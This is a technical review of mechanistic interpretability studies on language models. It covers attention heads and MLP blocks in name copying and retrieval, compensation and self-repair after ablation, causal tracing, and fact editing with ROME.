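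When the other words in the prompt could not attend to the name, the model often gave a different version of it, such as "George" for "Orwell", even though the last position could still read the name directly. In the two templates with the most wrong answers, restoring this attention in only two layers brought back many exact copies, and layers 5 and 6 were the most effective pair. But when the last position could not attend to the name, the model almost never produced it from the other words alone. In those two templates, the other words seem to help mainly by directing later attention towards the name. Early attention can therefore matter for copying a name exactly, even though late attention reads it.

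The windows restrict only attention to the name. The MLP blocks kept running throughout, so these tests don't show what they contribute.

### Heads and "neurons" behind network records

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, returned to searching for individual heads, with more controls than most earlier studies. They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one of the two. They zeroed each candidate head in turn, measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer's first token, and then patched the 50 heads with the largest effects in both directions.

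To test specificity, they repeated the ablations on three other tasks: naming the record's category, saying what "IP" stands for, and doing a sum. A head's selectivity is

$$\mathrm{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{record}}(h) - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_{\text{category}}(h) + \Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}(h) + \Delta_{\text{sum}}(h)\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss of log-probability on each task. A head that costs 0.6 on records and 0.1, 0.2 and 0 on the others has a selectivity of 0.5. They kept the 20 heads with the strongest patching effects among those with positive selectivity, then discarded any whose activity also signalled a record when the question was only about vocabulary. This left one to nine heads per model.

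A simple classifier trained on these heads' outputs recognised record retrieval with 99.5–100% accuracy on held-out prompts. A classifier trained on all 20 heads was just as accurate, but it also flagged every request for an IP address that came without a record. The final filter eliminated these false positives in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. In four of the five models, even the filtered classifier flagged a question about a flight gate, so the filtered classifiers may detect retrieval of any short, specific item.

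A classifier can show what information a head's output contains, but not whether the model's answer depends on it. To test this, Kadir and colleagues patched all the selected heads together at the last position. To test necessity, they replaced the heads' outputs on the retrieval question with their outputs on the category question. To test sufficiency, they did the reverse. The table gives the resulting loss or gain in the log-probability of the requested address.

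| Model | Heads searched | Heads selected | Loss (necessity) | Gain (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 128 | 9 | 0.103 | 9.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 128 | 4 | 0.020 | 2.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 1 | 0.000 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 280 | 5 | 0.000 | 3.33 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 224 | 2 | 0.000 | 0.18 |

The gains were larger than for the same number of random heads in every model, so the selected heads carry information that promotes the answer. But the models hardly depended on them, since even the largest loss, 0.103, reduces the answer's probability by only about 10%. Kadir and colleagues suggest that some log-probabilities were too close to zero to fall much, but a log-probability near zero means a probability near 1, which can fall a long way. A probability near 1 can hide a modest loss of logits, but it would not stay near 1 if the model had lost an indispensable set of heads, so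 other components must be able to supply the answer.

The neurons in this study are single dimensions of a head's output, not neurons in an MLP block. In Qwen3.5-4B, one dimension distinguished retrieval from the other tasks as well as all nine selected heads did. In Qwen3-8B, the best dimension did little better than guessing, although the whole head worked almost perfectly. On records from an independent source, classifiers based on single dimensions did worse than chance in three models, while those based on whole heads still worked well. The study tested no MLP neurons, so its results don't show whether retrieval depends on them.

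The study also did not test the 24 linear-attention layers in each Qwen3.5 model. Its 128 candidates were the heads of the other eight layers, which use softmax attention. In Qwen3.5-9B, the dimensions that ranked highest by ablation and by correlation belong to heads in layers 23 and 19, two of the softmax layers that Zeng and colleagues found to read from the dictionary. The two studies agree on where this model looks up the answer, but a search limited to softmax heads could not have found the linear-attention layers that determine which entry the model looks up.

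## Name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small and the components that compensate for their removal

A model can lose heads that normally help with a task and still do the task well, as several of the retrieval studies found. Researchers first described this compensation in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of the behaviour to 26 heads, including three that copy "Mary" to the output. Removing those three together reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads' contributions changed.

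Later studies found similar compensation in larger models, some of it in MLP blocks, but they disagree about its cause. Some components may take over the ablated component's role only after it is removed, while others may have been offsetting its effect all along and do so less once it is gone.

### The task and the heads

The task is called indirect object identification, because "Mary" is the indirect object of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, probably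 because it counts an answer as right only if the name has a higher logit than every other token.

Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
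| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Mark where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Mark the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Shift the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
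| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | varies | Mostly matter once the name movers are gone |

At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". Unlike in repeated text, that word would be a bad prediction here, and later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is encoded.

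### Working backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found. For every sentence they made a second one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Emma gave a drink to", which has no right answer. They ran the model on both and saved the activations. They then ran it on the original sentence again, replacing one head's activation with the one from the second sentence and holding every other head's at its original value. Because the other heads were fixed, any change in the logit difference had reached the output without passing through another head.

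This is path patching with the output as the receiver. Testing whether a head affects a later head's query meant saving the query from the run with frozen heads, putting it into a fresh run of the original sentence, and recomputing everything after that point.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero), 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference. These heads, called name movers, put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that such negative heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

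To check that the name movers copy names in general, *Interpretability in the Wild* took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP block and passed it through a head's value and output matrices. For the name movers, the name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The next stage was the name movers' queries, which depend on the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject). When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. To separate them, the researchers took the heads' outputs from altered sentences. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name, but its first occurrence is in the other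 position. Inserting the outputs from such sentences changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Outputs from sentences with unrelated names in the original positions lowered it only to 2.45. A simple formula fitted all six combinations, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{name}}$$

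Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. This is better evidence than a drop after ablation, because altering the signal changed the answer in a specific and predictable way.

If the model discards the repeated name, as this account holds, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without knowing about the heads. In a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, they also found a small set of heads with direct effects on the output, but not all of these attended to the two names.

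### Three tests of the circuit

A backwards search finds heads that matter but can't show that the list is complete, so Wang and colleagues defined three tests. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit, with every head outside it ablated. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that ablation removed only information about the names.

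Faithfulness is the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ between the full model's score and the circuit's. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score of 3.56. Numbers in an appendix imply a score of 2.62 for the same circuit, or 74%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms, each able to produce the whole effect alone, and a researcher finds only one. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful, but removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because only the model still produces the effect.

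A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. When they built subsets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. These subsets mixed classes, and one had two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues could not explain what their circuit was missing in these cases.

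Minimality requires that for every head $v$ there is a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold. The formula also ignores the direction of the change. With the other two name movers removed, removing 9.6 increased the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, yet this still counted as evidence for keeping it in the circuit.

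Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A 13-head circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit with twice as many heads. Negative heads lower a circuit's logit difference and helpful heads raise it, so the effects of omitting both can cancel out. The smaller circuit did much worse than the larger one on completeness, which Wang and colleagues tested by removing whole classes or random subsets of heads.

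### What the MLP blocks contributed

Wang and colleagues ablated only heads in these tests. They left all 12 MLP blocks on, so the 26 heads and the MLP blocks together kept 87% of the logit difference. In the search for these heads, they patched one head and froze the others but let the MLP blocks recompute their outputs. A head's "direct" effect therefore includes whatever later MLP blocks did with its output. The copying check also used vectors that the first MLP block had already processed.

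"Interpretability in the Wild" reports, in an appendix, the effect of ablating GPT-2 Small's MLP blocks one at a time. Removing the first block reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing any other block had little effect. But removing the other 11 together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. From the single-block tests alone, a reader would have concluded that only the first block mattered, although the others are jointly necessary.

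It is unclear how much of this drop comes from redundancy. If the losses added up, 11 blocks with an average loss of 0.42 logits each would produce the whole drop of about 4.7. Removing 11 of a model's 12 MLP blocks might also damage almost any behaviour, and Wang and colleagues did not compare this drop with the effect on another task. Attention-only networks can learn a version of this task, so MLP blocks are not needed in principle, but GPT-2 Small does need them. Wang and colleagues' circuit does not show what they do. Later researchers studied this by scoring every head and MLP block on the same task.

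### How the backup heads appeared

Several classes in the circuit contain more than one head with the same role, so Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers to check whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to fail. If they had relied on this loss alone, they would have rated the name movers as almost irrelevant.

They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads with direct effects on the output. From these they chose eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. They labelled all eight "backup name movers", although the heads do quite different things. Four closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both. One mostly copies "John", and another attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

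After the ablation, both negative name movers also subtracted less from the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and 10.7 even began to add to it. The logit difference persisted partly for this reason and partly because other heads added more to it.

The 26 heads in the circuit do not seem to account for all the compensation. With all heads outside the circuit ablated, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, about 19%. In the full model, removing them lowered it by only 5%, which suggests that heads outside the circuit also compensated.

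Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way might learn to work around missing parts.

### Removing whole layers

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested for compensation in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The team used resample ablation on one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time, at the last position. They used 15 replacements for each prompt because the effect of a single replacement varied a lot.

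For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with the drop in that logit when they removed the layer. They expected the drop to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer also takes away input that later layers need, but for most layers and prompts the drop was smaller.

One reason was that another attention layer contributed more. When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 compensated for part of the missing contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

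The other reason was an effect called erasure. Late MLP blocks often lowered the logit of the most likely answer, but did so less when an attention layer supporting that answer was removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 logits and a later MLP block responds by subtracting 1.5, for a net effect of 0.5. Removing the attention layer removes both contributions, so the measured loss is 0.5. The 1.5-logit gap between the layer's contribution and the measured loss can look like compensation, although no component has taken over the layer's work.

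At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Changes in attention mattered more after ablations in early layers. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLP blocks, so measuring only attention would have missed nearly all of it. Layer 23's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts.

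McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which shows that it can develop without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout could still have made compensation stronger in GPT-2 Small. Because they removed whole layers, they could not tell which heads were responsible, or whether losing a single head would trigger the same response.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

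Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads instead, and used ordinary text instead of a special task. They tested models from several families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, with up to a million tokens per model. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not appear in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

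Self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it, but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If removing a helpful head gives a negative value, later components have also got worse, and Rushing and Nanda treat this as breakage instead of self-repair.

Each head had a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so self-repair was measured on the 2% of tokens where that effect was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested, but it was rarely complete. It varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model predicted the right token better without the head, and for some heads the direct effect barely predicted the loss after ablation. An average such as "70% restored" would hide this variation.

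Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scaling factor before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream slightly smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ is the original factor and $S'$ is the factor after ablation, then for a head in the last layer of a model where no MLP block comes after it,

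$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the scaling factor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, without any change in another head or neuron.

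The amount of self-repair depends partly on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head even raised the right token's logit on tokens where that head had been adding to it.

Rushing and Nanda give the share due to normalisation as about 30%, but they define it in two ways. In their summary it is a share of self-repair, but in their measurement it is a share of the head's direct effect, with values for individual tokens limited to between 0 and 100%. The two can differ a lot. In the example with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, normalisation would account for 0.09 logits under the first definition and 0.15 under the second. They describe the figure as a rough indication.

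MLP neurons also compensate for missing heads. Rushing and Nanda found that the erasure described by McGrath and colleagues often comes from a few neurons in a block. These neurons lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less when the head is missing. The last MLP block of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on over 40% of the tokens they examined, the neuron that compensated most made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

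Rushing and Nanda did not calculate a total share for these opposing neurons. They suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last block also change slightly, in both directions, and that most of these changes cancel out. A few neurons can therefore appear to repair more than the whole block does.

They were less worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important one usually stands out even if self-repair hides part of its effect. The risk of missing a component is greatest when its importance is borderline, and in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, such as the Mary and John task.

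To explain the backup heads, Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest to do it also removes the signal for the job. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. They call this the iterative inference hypothesis. As evidence, they found that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. Backup heads also began copying names on the test sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, this amounts to zeroing every head and MLP block in between, which is a much larger disruption than removing three heads. The hypothesis also fits some heads badly, since Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired, though they did not measure this systematically.

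### Opposition that exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair is mostly opposition that was already present before the ablation. If one component subtracts in proportion to another's output, it will subtract less when that output is removed. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish this from a component that switches on after the other is removed, which is why Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps.

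They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to various values and described each value $v$ by its dose:

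$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m$ is the average of the core neuron's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. The dose is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron's activation is set to $m$, and −1 when it is set to its value on the partner statement.

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -4$. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × 3/(−4), or −1.5. Zero ablation therefore pushes this neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does, although it is supposed to remove the information about which statement is true. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be extreme when the two activations are close together. The largest in the data had a size of 5.1.

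At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right answer. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core shifted correspondingly there, and recorded the change in the model's preference. Most of these units were single MLP neurons, and the rest were directions in the outputs of heads or MLP blocks. They propose that the contribution changes along a straight line:

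$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A counterweight is a unit with a negative slope $\gamma$, and a relay is one with a positive slope. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted values on true statements were $b = -0.33$ and $\gamma = -0.73$. Its contribution was about −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at the midpoint and +0.40 with the core fully swapped. A researcher who compared only the intact and fully swapped states might call this neuron a backup, but it already reduced the preference for the right answer by about one logit in the intact model.

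Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues examined, 68 followed the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. They counted a unit as following the law if its slope was reliably different from zero, which doesn't by itself show that a straight line is the right shape. The lines predicted results at doses left out of the fit, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. But joining the nearest measured points predicted those results better, and so did a curve with a quadratic term. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off and the law failed. The data are good evidence that these units respond gradually, and the straight line is a useful approximation. The units were chosen because their output weights favoured or opposed words related to truth, so 68 of 81 is not an estimate for units in general.

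Ahmad and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They swapped the outputs of two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured ten heads in the two later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, at −0.886, which was seven times the next largest. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when 10.7 was included in the swap, which suggests that 11.10 receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7.

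The evidence is less convincing for the backup heads. Two of Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads are in layer 9, where the swap can't affect them. Four of the other six followed the law. The remaining two, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero, though they are among the four that most resemble name movers. This may be because the third name mover was still working, whereas Wang and colleagues had removed all three. The count also depends on the analysis. With a different reference for the contributions, all ten heads followed the law. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads no longer followed it, and one in layer 8, which the swap can't reach, appeared to follow it.

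A negative slope also doesn't mean that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. A head with $b = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.1$ would contribute nothing at a dose of 1 and 0.1 logits at a dose of 0. It would follow the law exactly, yet it would begin to help only as the name movers' signal weakened, much as Wang and colleagues described. Its contribution would still grow gradually, rather than appearing only after the name movers failed. Ahmad and colleagues say they can't rule out true switching, in which a component with almost no response in the intact model becomes active only after an ablation.

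Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation examined in the experiments on true and false statements. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because the interventions were different. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with its value from a partner statement doesn't necessarily do so.

### Many heads with small effects

A group of heads can also matter much more than any one of its members without any self-repair. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept both images and text on pictures of, for example, a blue strawberry. They asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was and what colour a strawberry usually is, and kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. Using activation patching, they selected heads that helped produce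 the remembered colour, then set these heads to zero at the last position, one at a time and all together. They counted an answer as flipped if it changed from the remembered colour to the one in the picture.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Pictures used | 212 | 121 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the strongest single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
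| Share of the group's flips that no single head could cause | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group of heads flipped 145 answers, 124 of which did not flip when any one head was removed by itself. In PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's flips. Testing one head at a time would have found the main head in PaliGemma but greatly underestimated the group's effect in Qwen-VL.

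Lietzow and colleagues interpret the difference as redundancy, but contributions that add up could produce the same pattern, because an answer changes only when the total loss exceeds the remembered colour's lead. Removing a single head still reduced that lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even where the effect was spread over many heads. When Singh and colleagues deleted induction heads one at a time, accuracy also failed to reflect additive losses.

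Measuring flips therefore can't distinguish between additive contributions, redundancy and self-repair. Adding up the logit losses from ablating each head alone, and comparing the total with the loss from ablating the whole group, would help distinguish the first two. To show self-repair, researchers would also have to find that the direct effects of the remaining components changed after an ablation, as Rushing and Nanda did.

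Zeroing a whole group of heads probably didn't damage the models more generally, since it changed only 2.4% of answers about the colour in the picture in Qwen-VL 7B and 0.8% in PaliGemma 3B. Lietzow and colleagues also removed MLP blocks that had passed the same selection. Removing two blocks in Qwen-VL 7B flipped 28.8% of the answers about the usual colour. In the smaller Qwen-VL 3B, removing three blocks flipped 74.0%, not far below the 84.9% for removing its nine selected heads. No MLP block in PaliGemma 3B passed the selection, but the selection tested blocks by patching them one at a time, which can miss blocks that matter only together.

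## Recalled facts and arithmetic signs, where MLP blocks carry much of the effect

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to recall the city, because it isn't in the prompt. Attention can bring the words "Space Needle" to the last position, but some component has to link the tower to the city. Researchers who tested both MLP blocks and attention found that MLP blocks do much of this recall at the position of the tower's name, and that attention heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

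A later study examined wrong plus and minus signs in worked mathematics. Removing single heads had little effect, but removing several MLP blocks together had a large effect in three of five models. In both cases, researchers also tried to change the behaviour at the location they had identified, but how well this worked was a poor guide to whether the location was right.

### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing, mainly on GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters). They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), which usually stops the model from answering correctly. With the noise still in place, they restored one activation to its value from the clean run and measured how many percentage points the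 correct answer's probability rose.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, adding noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had expected a strong effect just before the answer, but not at the subject.

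The residual stream contains the output of every earlier component, so they next restored only the outputs of MLP blocks or only those of attention layers. Restoring one layer's output at a time had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once, about a fifth of the model.

| Outputs restored | Position | Layers in the best window | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | Last token of the subject | 13–22 | 6.6 |
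| Attention | Last token of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Attention | Last token of the prompt | 28–37 | 8.0 |

At the subject, the MLP blocks have about four times the effect of attention. But attention at the end of the prompt has the largest effect in the table. A study that restored only attention would have found that effect and placed factual recall in the upper layers, with no sign that anything was missing. The two effects are compatible because the attention outputs restored at the end already contain whatever the MLP blocks computed at the subject.

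The width of the windows also limits the claim to a range of middle layers. Single-layer effects were negligible, so testing one block at a time would have missed the MLP contribution altogether.

These tests all measure sufficiency. To test whether the model needs the MLP blocks, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. Holding attention at its corrupted values produced no such pattern. Information from the lower layers therefore has to pass through the middle MLP blocks to have its effect. This is stronger evidence for the role of the MLP blocks than the window results alone.

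### From the name to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues divided recall into two stages. MLP blocks in the lower layers add many attributes of the subject to the stream at its last token, and attention then extracts the attribute that completes the prompt. To find which links between positions mattered for the prediction, they blocked attention between chosen positions at chosen layers. Blocking a link can show that it is critical, but if blocking it has little effect, the information may simply have crossed at an earlier layer. They also found that attention layers often encode associations between subjects and attributes in their weights, so heads may supply some knowledge as well as move it.

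A team at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They measured the direct effect of every head and MLP block at the last position. A few heads stood out, especially head 20 in layer 16, which attends to the last token of the athlete's name. The team built a simple classifier from this head's value and output matrices and the model's output weights for the three sports. The classifier picked the right sport 98% of the time when applied to the residual stream at the name.

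The same classifier was already about 90% accurate on the stream at layer 6, ten layers below the head. A search limited to heads might have missed this and attributed recall of the sport to the head. The team then replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 upwards with their averages while the model processed the name, and accuracy fell only slightly. When they also removed the rest of the prompt, the classifier still reached 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers included.

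The heads in the first two layers are needed to combine the parts of a name, since a first name or surname alone seldom identifies an athlete. MLP blocks 2 to 6 can then map the combined name to a sport without further use of attention. The head in layer 16 reads out the result that these blocks have already produced.

Several such contributions can add up to one answer. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai and colleagues found distinct mechanisms that each push towards the right answer, but none is enough by itself. Earlier work on factual recall had missed some of these mechanisms, which the team found only by widening its search.

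Suppose four mechanisms each add 1.5 logits to the right answer, and a wrong answer would lead by 4 logits without them. With all four, the right answer wins by 2. Removing any one leaves it ahead by 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change, but keeping only one leaves it 2.5 behind. A researcher who measured accuracy would find that no single mechanism was necessary or sufficient.

The balance between MLP blocks and attention also varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks to recall at the subject's last token. Meng and colleagues had already noticed a larger role for early attention in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2. Attention may store facts in these models, but it also has to join "Space" to "Needle" before any block can look up the tower, so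 blocking it would damage recall even if the MLP blocks stored every fact. Either way, the result for GPT-2 XL can't replace testing both MLP blocks and attention in another model.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tried to confirm their finding by changing facts at the place they had identified. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), alters the second matrix $W$ of one MLP block. It treats the block's neuron activations at the subject's last token as a key $k_*$, and searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. It then changes the matrix so that this key produces that vector:

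$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ summarises keys from ordinary text and limits the disturbance to other facts. The vector $\Lambda$ is scaled so that the second equation holds.

In tests on 7,500 false facts, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME always preferred the new answer to the old one on the prompt used for the edit, and did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On related subjects that should not have changed, it still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the model prefer the new answer every time, but lowered the score on related subjects to 40.4%. Getting the model to repeat a new fact is therefore easy if side effects on other facts are ignored, so the case for ROME rests on its scores for paraphrases and related subjects.

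Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, near the centre of the best tracing window. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the facts are stored there.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues objected to this step. They found that causal tracing did not predict where edits would succeed. A successful edit at one layer also doesn't show that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger, that the model could only have been changed at that layer, or that this layer was the best choice.

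Editing an MLP block can change a model's answer even if that block contributed nothing to the old one. Suppose ten middle MLP blocks each contribute 0.3 logits to "Seattle", for a total of 3, and a researcher edits a different block so that it adds 6 logits to "Paris". As long as later heads read from that position, the model now answers "Paris". The old fact is still spread over the ten blocks, but the new one outweighs it. ROME can make such an edit because it optimises the block's output vector for its effect on the answer, regardless of which blocks produced the old answer.

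Causal tracing measures which activations carry a fact in the unedited model, and that measurement could be right even if another layer were easier to edit. Hase and colleagues' result therefore doesn't refute causal tracing, but it does undermine using successful edits to confirm where a fact is stored, and using tracing to choose where to edit. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 is very weak evidence of where the original fact was.

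### Wrong signs in worked mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. On one 4×4 determinant, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus in front of the third term where the rule requires a plus. The term therefore contributed +120 instead of −120, and the model answered 323 rather than 83.

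They used determinants and integration by parts, a calculus method whose formula adds a minus sign each time it is applied. The five models were Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. For each error, they fed the model its own solution up to the token before the wrong sign. They then measured the lead, the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. A negative change in the lead means the ablation weakened the error.

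They chose layers using 1,000 cases and fixed their predictions before scoring 2,253 new cases. Gemma is a partial exception because its advance plan named layers 55 and 58, but the main results use 58 and 60. According to an appendix, these stood out only in the new cases.

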